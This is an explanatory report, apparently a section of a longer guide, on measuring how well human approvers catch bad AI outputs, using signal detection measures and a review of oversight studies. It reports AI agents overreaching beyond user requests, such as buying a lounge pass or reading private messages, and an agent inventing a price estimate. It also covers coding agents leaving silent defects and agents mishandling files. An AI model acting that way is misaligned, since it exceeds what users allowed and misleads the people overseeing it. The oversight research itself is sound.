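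A panel of experts needs to score decisions from real work, because there is no planted error to check against and the facts may be unclear. The experts should see only what the operator saw at the time, not what happened afterwards. Each should score the decision alone before the group discusses it, so that the others don't simply defer to the most senior person.

The panel's benchmark is a competent approver on an ordinary day. Examination designers use a similar benchmark to set pass marks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Angoff method, in which judges estimate the chance that a minimally competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each question. If the estimates averaged 0.8 across 20 bad drafts, an approver would need to catch 16 to pass.

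When experts disagree, the remedy depends on the reason. If they made different assumptions about a missing fact, the testers can add the fact to the case. If the company's rule is unclear, for example on whether two invoices just under the limit count as one payment, management has to decide. Peh and colleagues would write down each ruling as a principle so that later graders treat similar cases alike. Until management decides, they would not hold the doubtful point against the candidate. If good experts still disagree given the same facts and rules, the test should accept both decisions or leave the case out.

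Some disagreements about whether an operator made a good decision are about values. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions, which cannot all be satisfied at once. Whether an operator should have rejected an AI system's ranking of job applicants as unfair may therefore depend on the definition, and the organisation has to choose one before it can score operators.

### Oversight as signal detection

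Once each draft has a right answer, testers can count the operator's errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes doing this with signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. Gaube and colleagues also describe monitoring this way, with overseers collecting clues until the evidence of a problem seems strong enough to act on.

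In the theory, the approver forms an impression of how suspicious each draft is. Bad drafts seem more suspicious than good ones on average, but the two groups overlap, because some forgeries look clean and some genuine invoices look odd. The approver rejects every draft that seems more suspicious than a certain level, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more bad drafts but also blocks more good ones. To catch more bad drafts while blocking fewer good ones, the approver has to get better at telling them apart.

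Two measures follow from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, FA, which is the share of acceptable drafts that the operator rejects:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can calculate z.

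Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions that bad and acceptable drafts make. An operator who can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the distance between the operator's cut-off and the neutral point, where the two bell curves cross. An operator with a positive c needs more evidence to reject a draft and so leans towards release, while one with a negative c leans towards rejection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) uses this convention, but the article on signal detection in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, prints the formula for c without the minus sign. Anyone comparing published values should therefore check the direction first.

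### Two operators compared

Suppose two approvers each see 200 drafts, of which 20 are bad and 180 are good.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts rejected | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Good drafts rejected | 18 of 180 | 72 of 180 |
| Hit rate | 75% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| d′ | 0.67 − (−1.28) = 1.96 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 |
| c | −½(0.67 − 1.28) = 0.30 | −½(1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51 |
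| Correct decisions | 88.5% | 63% |

B catches more bad drafts but is worse at telling bad from good. B's hit rate is higher because B rejects more readily, which also blocks four times as many good payments. With only 20 bad drafts each, chance could easily produce this gap in d′, so the company would need more cases before ranking the two people on it. Chance is much less likely to produce the difference in c.

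The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for these measures. Someone who released all 200 drafts without reading them would be right 90% of the time, and so would outscore both A and B.

Low sensitivity may require better information or training, while a badly placed criterion may require clearer instructions or different incentives. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because their criterion changes, so remedies for declining sensitivity would fail. In another of their examples, radiologists classified the same X-rays differently, partly because their criteria differed. Radiologists were later told to examine all the images with a low criterion first, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

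Chen and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in their AI overseers. The overseers read a recommendation either alone or with an account of the steps that had supposedly led to it. The most elaborate account lowered average accuracy from 80% with no account to 70%. Sensitivity did not fall (d′ was 2.42 without the account and 2.68 with it), but c moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers still caught practically every error, but they rejected many more correct recommendations. The study had no human overseers, who may react differently to a detailed account.

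The formulas fail when an operator catches every bad draft or never blocks a good one, because z is infinite for shares of 0 and 1. The usual solution is the log-linear rule, which adds 0.5 to the number of rejected drafts and 1 to the total in each group. An operator who rejects all 20 bad drafts then has a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. An alternative changes only the extreme values, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the group's number of drafts. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two in simulations. The log-linear rule usually gave less biased estimates and always erred low, while the alternative could err in either direction.

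For a fair comparison, testers should apply the log-linear rule to everyone, including operators without extreme rates. It lowers A's d′ to 1.91 and B's to 1.43. Even with the rule, a short test can lower an operator's score. At A's false-alarm rate, an operator who caught 5 out of 5 bad drafts would have a d′ of about 2.65, while one who caught 20 out of 20 would have about 3.25.

The formulas also assume that the impressions of bad and good drafts follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider equal spread particularly doubtful, and testers can't check it from yes-or-no decisions. If the spreads differ, d′ changes with the criterion, and part of the gap between A and B could come from B's readiness to reject. Testers can check by asking operators to rate each draft, for example from 1 (certainly good) to 6 (certainly bad). Each boundary between adjacent ratings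 serves as a separate criterion, giving several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates for the same person.

### What a miss costs and what a needless block costs

Whether A's or B's criterion is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless block. B missed three fewer bad drafts than A but blocked 54 more good ones, so B's results are better for the company only if a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a needless block. Even then, the company might do better by asking A to be stricter. With A's sensitivity, a criterion low enough to catch 18 of the 20 bad drafts, as B did, should block about 45 good ones, compared with B's 72.

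Chen and colleagues did a similar calculation for their AI overseers, assuming equal numbers of correct and flawed recommendations. Adding a detailed account removed the few remaining misses but produced so many false alarms that it would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

The best criterion also depends on how common bad drafts are. Peh and colleagues give a general formula, which can be simplified by counting only the costs of errors. The operator should reject a draft if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad draft as from a good one, where

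β = (good drafts for each bad one) × (cost of a needless block ÷ cost of a miss)

If the two bell curves have equal spread, the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. Suppose a miss costs €8,000 and a needless block costs €20 in staff time.

| | In the test | In ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| β | 0.0225 | about 2.5 |
| Best c for operator A | −1.94 | 0.47 |
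| Bad drafts A would then catch | 99.8% | about 70% |
| Good drafts A would then block | 83% | about 7% |

A's criterion of 0.30 is far too lenient for the test but close to the best one for the job. If the company rewarded A for keeping costs low in the test, it would train A to block most genuine payments. It should instead use the test to estimate sensitivity, then work out the best criterion from the real costs and the real share of bad drafts.

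Operators can't find this criterion unless someone gives them the figures. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people choose a poor criterion because they misjudge how common the targets are, the gain or loss from each result, or how closely other items resemble the targets. An approver who hears about every missed fraud but never about a supplier who waited three weeks for a genuine payment will probably misjudge how much harm each kind of error does.

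### Escalation, time and use of evidence

Approvers can also escalate a draft instead of releasing or rejecting it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) shows one way to handle a third option. Participants judged whether a teammate was an AI or a human, or answered "not sure". The researchers calculated d′ from the definite answers and reported the "not sure" answers separately.

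This method could hide a problem with an approver who escalates every difficult draft, since their d′ on the easy ones that remain may be excellent. The company should report how many bad and how many good drafts each person escalated, and calculate d′ both with escalations left out and with escalations counted as rejections. If the two values differ greatly, much depends on what happens to the escalated drafts.

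An escalation is correct if the decision belongs to someone else. Peh and colleagues require a person to leave such decisions to their owner and to pass on what they know. An approver who waives the payment limit for an urgent invoice fails this test, even if the invoice is genuine. An approver who sends the finance manager every routine draft also fails, because those decisions were the approver's own. The message should include what the approver found, such as "the account differs from the register and nobody answers the supplier's phone", because "please check" leaves the manager to start again.

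Time matters when there is a deadline, since rejecting a payment is useless once the money has left. Testers can set a time limit and also record separately how long correct and incorrect decisions took. Peh and colleagues keep speed out of the score because a candidate who sends off the AI's work unread will always be the fastest. They report speed only for candidates who reach the passing standard.

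An operator can also reject a bad draft for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues call it a right-reason hit when the overseer rejects a flawed recommendation and names the requirement it breaks, and 98% of hits in their study met this standard. At the payment company, an approver who rejects a forged invoice because the logo looks blurred has made a hit, but might approve a better forgery with the same false account number. Testers can identify such lucky hits from their notes on the register and the stated reason.

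The reasons given for false alarms are also useful. When Chen and colleagues showed the AI overseers reviews without naming the restaurants, the overseers complained about the missing names in about 60% of their false alarms. After the researchers labelled the reviews, the complaint disappeared and false alarms fell sharply, though not to zero. Judged by the score alone, the overseers would have seemed too suspicious, when much of the problem was how the evidence was displayed.

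### Confidence and accuracy

Testers can ask operators how sure they are of each decision, then compare their confidence in right and wrong decisions. If approvers are less sure when they are wrong, the company can send the drafts they are unsure about to a second person, but this safeguard doesn't work for approvers who are just as sure of their mistakes.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI coding agent that sometimes made errors the visible checks did not reveal. When participants missed such an error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Seeing their results halfway through did not noticeably improve how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy.

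Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work worked better. The 16 people who caught one hidden error and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the error. The ratings did not show which people checked more than others, so a manager should compare an approver's rating with that person's own usual level. Gaze did not reliably indicate success, and heart and breathing measurements did not separate caught errors from missed ones.

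AI overseers can have the same problem with confidence. In Chen and colleagues' study, the model with the most false alarms had an average reported confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Another model's reported confidence was almost 16 points lower when it was wrong, so its mistakes would be much easier to pick out.

### Why approval rates and review times mislead

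Approval rates and review times don't show whether an operator made good decisions, although companies can get both from their logs without planting any errors. Operator A released 167 of the 200 drafts, an approval rate of 83.5%. Someone who rejected 33 drafts at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about three of the 20 bad ones.

A rising approval rate is as ambiguous as the 95% figure for the Spanish police officers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking how acceptance changes with fatigue and task complexity. If people accept more as the work gets harder, they are probably giving in to the agent.

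Review time is more closely related to good checking, but it is still a weak measure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the error. A long review may also mean that the approver was confused or had stepped away. A very short review is more informative, because nobody can compare an invoice with the register in two seconds.

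Reviewers can become faster and more confident without becoming more or less accurate, so a company that measures only speed and confidence can wrongly conclude that their decisions have improved. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but the screen had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

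Using these figures as targets makes them even less reliable. Speed targets can have the effect they had in the Robodebt scheme, and an approver can meet a minimum review time by leaving each draft open for a while before pressing the same button.

### Agreement between graders

A computer can count hits and false alarms in scripted cases. Reasons and escalation messages need graders, who may disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

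κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each accept 90 out of 100 stated reasons, and agree on 90 of the 100. If they had graded at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on about 82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44, which indicates much weaker agreement than the 90% figure suggests.

Chen and colleagues had two AI judges classify the reasons for 934 false alarms, and the judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89. Two people then classified 103 of the reasons without seeing the judges' answers. The people agreed with each other at 0.87 and with the AI judges at 0.71 to 0.76. The agreement between the AI judges is therefore too high an estimate of how well they matched people.

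Agreement also varies with what the graders judge. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, reports agreement on each scoring item for 60 pieces of work, using a version of kappa for more than two graders. Kappa was 0.76 for the agent's decision on whether to go ahead, but only 0.56 for whether its report recommended a forbidden action. A company that finds such a gap should rewrite the scoring rule for the item with lower agreement before using it to judge anyone.

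Some graders are also consistently stricter than others. If one grader marks the morning shift and another the evening shift, the difference between the shifts may come from the graders. Having both mark the same sample shows whether one is stricter. Peh and colleagues propose checking an automated grader the same way. When an AI drafted much of the work, they recommend a grader from a different model family, because language models tend to favour their own text.

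### How simulator examinations grade decisions

Sensitivity counts all misses equally, although releasing a duplicate invoice for €50 is much less serious than sending €80,000 to a fraudster. Professions that examine people in simulators therefore give certain actions special weight.

In the United States, control-room operators at nuclear power plants take a simulator test to get their licence. Examiners write the scenario in advance, typically a series of equipment faults followed by a major accident, and list the actions they expect from each crew member. They designate some of these actions as critical tasks, which must matter for safety, start with a cue the crew can perceive, and have a measurable standard. For example, if the automatic shutdown fails, the crew may have to shut down the reactor by hand before a given point in the scenario. Examiners also assess general abilities, such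 as diagnosing the fault, following procedures and communicating.

The scenario itself creates the stress through alarms, limited time and overlapping faults. Examiners grade what the operators do, not how calm they seem.

Pilots' simulator tests combine numerical limits with judgement. European rules generally permit a deviation of 100 feet from the assigned height, but examiners must allow for turbulence. To rate decision-making, European researchers developed a scheme called NOTECHS, which covers how a crew diagnoses a problem, generates options, weighs the risks and reviews the result. Examiners may rate only behaviour they can observe. They may give a failing grade only if that behaviour affected flight safety or could have done so, and they must explain the grade. A captain who chooses an unusual airport for a diversion can therefore pass if the crew considered the fuel, the weather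 and the alternatives.

Medical schools have found that students can score well overall in a practical examination and still miss actions essential to patient safety. In many of these examinations, students go through a series of stations, some with actors trained to play patients, while an examiner completes a checklist. Peh and colleagues cite results from one school where many students with high overall marks had missed such actions. In some licensing examinations, a candidate who makes certain critical errors fails, whatever their other marks.

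A list of critical errors can easily grow too long. In their test of how well people work with AI, Peh and colleagues count an error as serious only if someone can point to it, if it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and if a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. A serious error limits the result, however good the rest of the work is. Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product, and so far they have tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates. When each skill had only one task, these candidates failed the entire test for a single careless mistake. With two tasks per skill, they no longer did, but they still failed the relevant area if they leaked private information.

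The payment company could combine both approaches by using ordinary drafts to estimate each approver's sensitivity and criterion, and adding a few critical cases with their own pass rule. In one case, the monitor might go down while forty payments to a single new account arrive in the queue. To pass, the approver would have to freeze the queue within a set time. A high d′ on the ordinary drafts would not make up for failing.

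## How often do people catch the bad AI actions they are asked to check?

In recent experiments, people caught between about 40% and 85% of an AI agent's bad actions or outputs. The rate depended largely on how easy the problem was to see. Players of an online game blocked 88% of plainly destructive commands. In a laboratory study, only 8% of the programmers who faced one well-hidden error fixed it. All the experiments used simulated tasks, so nobody lost real money or data by approving the wrong thing.

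### Actions that go beyond the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well people without a software background supervise an everyday assistant. The 113 participants each followed a simulated assistant through one day as it sorted an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrapped up the travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests required 11 of them. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those requests, for instance by buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

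One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, so they caught about 60%. They blocked about 6% of the required actions.

For one group of 44 participants, an AI model had already screened the actions. It let eight required actions run and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overreached. Yan told these participants that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, but they still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions.

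The remaining 35 participants set standing rules before the day began. They chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or could never act in each of four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. This gave the weakest protection, blocking only 40% of the overreach. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions. The table shows how often people said yes when the assistant asked.

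| Overreaching action | Approval of every action | Screening by a model | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
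| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", so it leaves out those who had already banned an action. This omission can't explain the whole difference. Even if the four people who never saw the request for the lounge pass had all refused it, 54% of the group would have approved it, compared with 32% of those asked to approve every action. The reason is unclear from Yan's data. Yan added participants to the rules group later, so recruitment was uneven, but the result was similar among those the software had originally assigned at random.

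The 40.3% may not be a true miss rate, because Yan decided which actions were overreach and told participants that there were no right or wrong answers. Yan counted confirming a flight as overreach, for example, but many people may have been glad to have theirs confirmed. When the flight confirmation is excluded, the group asked to approve or reject each action let through 32% of the overreach.

Other results are harder to explain by personal preference. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked participants what the assistant should do in similar situations. In the rules group, 56 of the overreaching actions that reached participants for a decision matched situations in which they had answered "never". They approved 24 of these. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, but a company could not rely on their earlier answers to limit the agent. Participants in all three groups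 also felt equally in control, although the groups' protection differed by about 20 percentage points.

### Dangerous commands in an online game

In 2026, the software developer Alex Wauters released a browser game, open to anyone, in which the player supervises a coding agent and must quickly approve or deny its commands. Some commands are routine, and others would destroy files or send passwords to a stranger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. On average, players missed a third of the threats.

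| Type of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the computer's settings | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running untrusted code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

The command players missed most often ran a script whose name suggested a routine analysis of the program. Players approved it 64.7% of the time, even though the game displayed the script's contents just above the request, including the part that sent data to an outside server. Many players apparently judged the command by its name. They missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to send data out or run untrusted code.

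Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 59% of the agent's requests to download software from the company's own internal server and 45% of its requests to delete old build files, a routine step. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but they did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands in only 20.8% of plays. In 7% of plays, they approved everything.

A perfect score in a single play is weak evidence of skill. A play had about ten decisions, three or four of which involved threats, so someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch them all about a quarter of the time.

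The overall miss rate is weak evidence of how often people miss threats in ordinary work, because about 34% of the commands were threats, players knew that the game was testing them, and they were racing a clock. Some answers were also debatable. For example, players split almost evenly on whether the agent could read one settings file, though reading it is dangerous only if the developer keeps passwords there. The differences between types of threat are more informative, because all players faced the same conditions.

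### Errors in work that looks finished

A reviewer can see a dangerous command when an agent requests permission to run it, but may have to find an error in finished work with nothing pointing to it. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, each of the 36 participants completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, where an automatic check failed and a comment named the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, where the code passed the check but was wrong.

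Participants easily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. In the easiest task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the program failed to return a balance of zero.

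Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the checking broke down:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the remaining two defects in other ways, such as reading the code. Nearly everyone checked something, but many people only reran the example or asked the agent to check its own work. Those who produced the right evidence usually understood it. Telling reviewers to be more careful may therefore help less than teaching them which test would expose a particular error. At the payment company, an approver who suspects a duplicate invoice would need to search for the order number, because rereading the draft will not reveal the duplicate.

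People improved with practice. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. They did not check more often in the second half, but they recognised more of the defects. Some of the improvement may have come from suspicion, as one participant said the results suggested a trap. Programming skill also seemed to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

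A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were given the second sequence, so this is weak evidence.

Gaze did not reliably indicate success, partly because the pattern across all participants reversed among those who fixed one defect and missed the other. Typing less was more closely related to success, with participants spending 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. A manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed could therefore underrate careful reviewers.

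### How much of the agent's work to show

Reviewers might catch more bad actions if the screen showed them more of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* examined this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web, and the standard screen listed its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

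The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the steps, 52% when shown a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake because it shows a sensible plan without showing whether the agent carried it out properly.

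The final study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the standard screen and linked each item to the evidence. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old one. The reported figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each screen. The difference came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the old screen. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one.

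The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so any requirement the agent wrongly described as complete had a green tick. The payment company could repeat the mistake by displaying "supplier verified" based on the agent's claim instead of the register.

### Websites designed to mislead

Sometimes the agent makes a bad choice because someone designed the page to cause it. Dark patterns are web designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box or a fee that appears only at the end. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause it or abandon the task.

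Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing the agent. The paper's text reports improvements for 14 designs, but its table shows better results for ten, equal results for four and worse results for two. The largest gain was for preselected options, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance fell from 40% to 25% for a page that falsely implied users had to register. Only 10 to 12 people faced each design in each condition, so one or two people could account for many of the smaller differences.

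This is encouraging, but it does not show that people improved the agent's decisions. Operator was the most cautious of the six agents that Tang and colleagues had tested. Without human oversight, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user at the other five. To measure what the overseer contributed, a test would have to compare the person and agent together with the agent alone.

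Much of the improvement came from participants abandoning tasks when the agent did something unexpected, often without recognising the manipulation. This protects the user but leaves the task undone. Overseers also looked at less of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Overseers reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many had to guess why the agent had chosen an item, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

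### Whether the human improves the result

A person can catch some of an AI's errors and still make the final results worse by changing correct answers. To find out whether the checking helps, researchers have to compare the person and the AI working together against the AI alone.

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or models did alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, people were more often right after shorter conversations, and most often right when they had not questioned the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy improves scores even if participants don't detect any of the model's errors,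 and it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. On questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full, conversation length made no difference.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions too hard for most participants. In the first, 192 people could discuss each question with a model that was right 75% of the time on its own. Their accuracy was 69%, significantly lower than the model's. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both possible answers had an accuracy of 73%, which was not clearly different from the model's.

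The other experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes doing research online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions from the model. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have worked at least as well.

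After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is poor evidence when a person doesn't know where to look, and experts judged only 39% of the suggested research questions likely to lead a layperson to the error. The research did help people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose less for the wrong ones. The participants were laypeople checking a 2023 model in specialist fields, and Recchia and colleagues caution that experts or better oversight methods might do better.

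In an earlier experiment, people were less likely to correct a recommendation when it was far off than when it was nearly right. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 participants predict other people's results in a maths test. Participants received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and some could adjust it. Those who could adjust it chose the model more often, but their changes made the predictions less accurate.

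The two researchers' summary, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, adds that the participants were students at ETH Zurich and saw only a short profile of each person. When they did correct a large error, they tended to change it by less. The loss of accuracy was not statistically significant for predictions based on the model's recommendations alone, so the experiment is better evidence that people failed to correct large errors than that oversight of a model does harm.

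A payment approver has an advantage over these students because the supplier register shows whether an account number is wrong, whereas nothing in a short profile could reliably show that a prediction was 30 points too high. An approver without access to the register would be in much the same position as the students.

### How developers check agents at work

Experiments measure what happens when someone reviews an action, but in ordinary work people may review only part of what an agent does, or none of it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked and mostly reviewed the finished code. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on that person to know exactly what the code did.

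Others used shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, or accepted code because it passed the tests. They skimmed the changes for anything odd. When they did not know a programming language or library, they often simply trusted the agent. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although AI models often make the same mistakes.

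The experiments suggest where these shortcuts fail. The silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the automatic checks, and a sensible plan led reviewers to accept wrong answers about the web searches. Still, a shortcut can be reasonable for a prototype that nobody will use. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, did not measure how many errors the developers missed. Of the 17 developers, 12 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did.

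Developers also prevented errors, rather than only catching them afterwards. Some listed files that the agent must never delete, worked out a detailed plan with it, or split a large job into small parts that were easier to check. A test that starts when the agent's output arrives doesn't measure this work. The payment company should likewise count a well-chosen payment limit as a success of human oversight, even though the approver never sees the drafts the limit blocks.

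*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough. For example, it showed a command but not how the command would affect the files. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how many failures reviewers prevented.

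### Comparing the catch rates

The table lists the results that come closest to a catch rate. The figure for web searches comes from the last of the three studies. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Study | What people had to catch | Share of cases that were bad | Caught | Good cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions outside the task | 39% | 60% | 6% |
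| Wauters | Dangerous commands | About 34% | About 66% | Up to 59% for one command |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects in code | 33%, plus 33% with visible failures | 39% | – |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Wrong answers from web searches | 50% | 54% | 0% to 8% |
| Tang and colleagues, with an agent | Manipulative web designs | 100% | 85% | – |

People caught bad actions most often when the request itself made the harm obvious, or when something else, such as a failed check, drew attention to it. They caught them least often when the output looked complete and they had to think of a test that would expose the error. Familiar names and sensible plans also made bad actions easier to miss. A red team that uses only crude forgeries will therefore overestimate how well an approver catches bad actions.

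Even the lower catch rates have some value. In Yan's study, having people approve every action stopped 60% of the overreach, all of which would have gone ahead without a check. Most programmers who produced the right evidence recognised the defect. Outside the laboratory, a student caught the malicious code from AISI's agent.

Suppose the payment company has 1,000 drafts, one of them fraudulent, and that, as before, a missed fraud costs €8,000 and a needless block costs €20. If an approver performed like the people who approved every action in Yan's study, the company would avoid an average of about €4,800 in fraud and spend about €1,200 on needless blocks. If the approver blocked 45% of good drafts, the rate at which the players blocked the clearing of old files, the needless blocks would cost about €9,000, more than the fraud. This calculation leaves out the approver's salary and assumes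 that the rates would stay the same when bad drafts are rare, which is unlikely.

The simple average of the five catch rates is 61%. Pooling all the decisions would give a figure close to the game's 66%, because the game supplied nearly all of them. Neither figure is a general catch rate for human oversight, because the participants ranged from laypeople to programmers and had anything from a few seconds to unlimited time.

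The definition of a catch also differed between studies. Yan's participants only had to press "deny", while the programmers had to find and repair the defect. If recognising the defect had been enough, the programmers' rate would have been at least 42%. Tang and colleagues counted abandoning the task as a success, even if the person hadn't noticed the manipulation.

The choice of test cases matters even more. Within the programming study, the rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, a wider range than across the five studies. Dissanayake and colleagues could have reported a much higher or lower overall figure by choosing different defects. The payment company could do the same when it writes its test suite, so it needs separate results for each type of bad draft.

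## What do time pressure, workload, rarity and persuasion do to an operator's decisions?

An approver who catches a false account number on a quiet morning may miss one on the last day of the month. A short deadline, a long queue, months without a fraud and a persuasive message can all lead to bad decisions, but they need different remedies because some pressures lower the approver's sensitivity (d′) and others raise the criterion (c). Testers distinguish these effects by changing one pressure at a time, by a known amount, and counting false alarms as well as hits.

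### Time pressure

People in a hurry examine less before they decide. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 people with no screening experience to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the image they examined. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5.

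| | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 90.4% | 83.7% |
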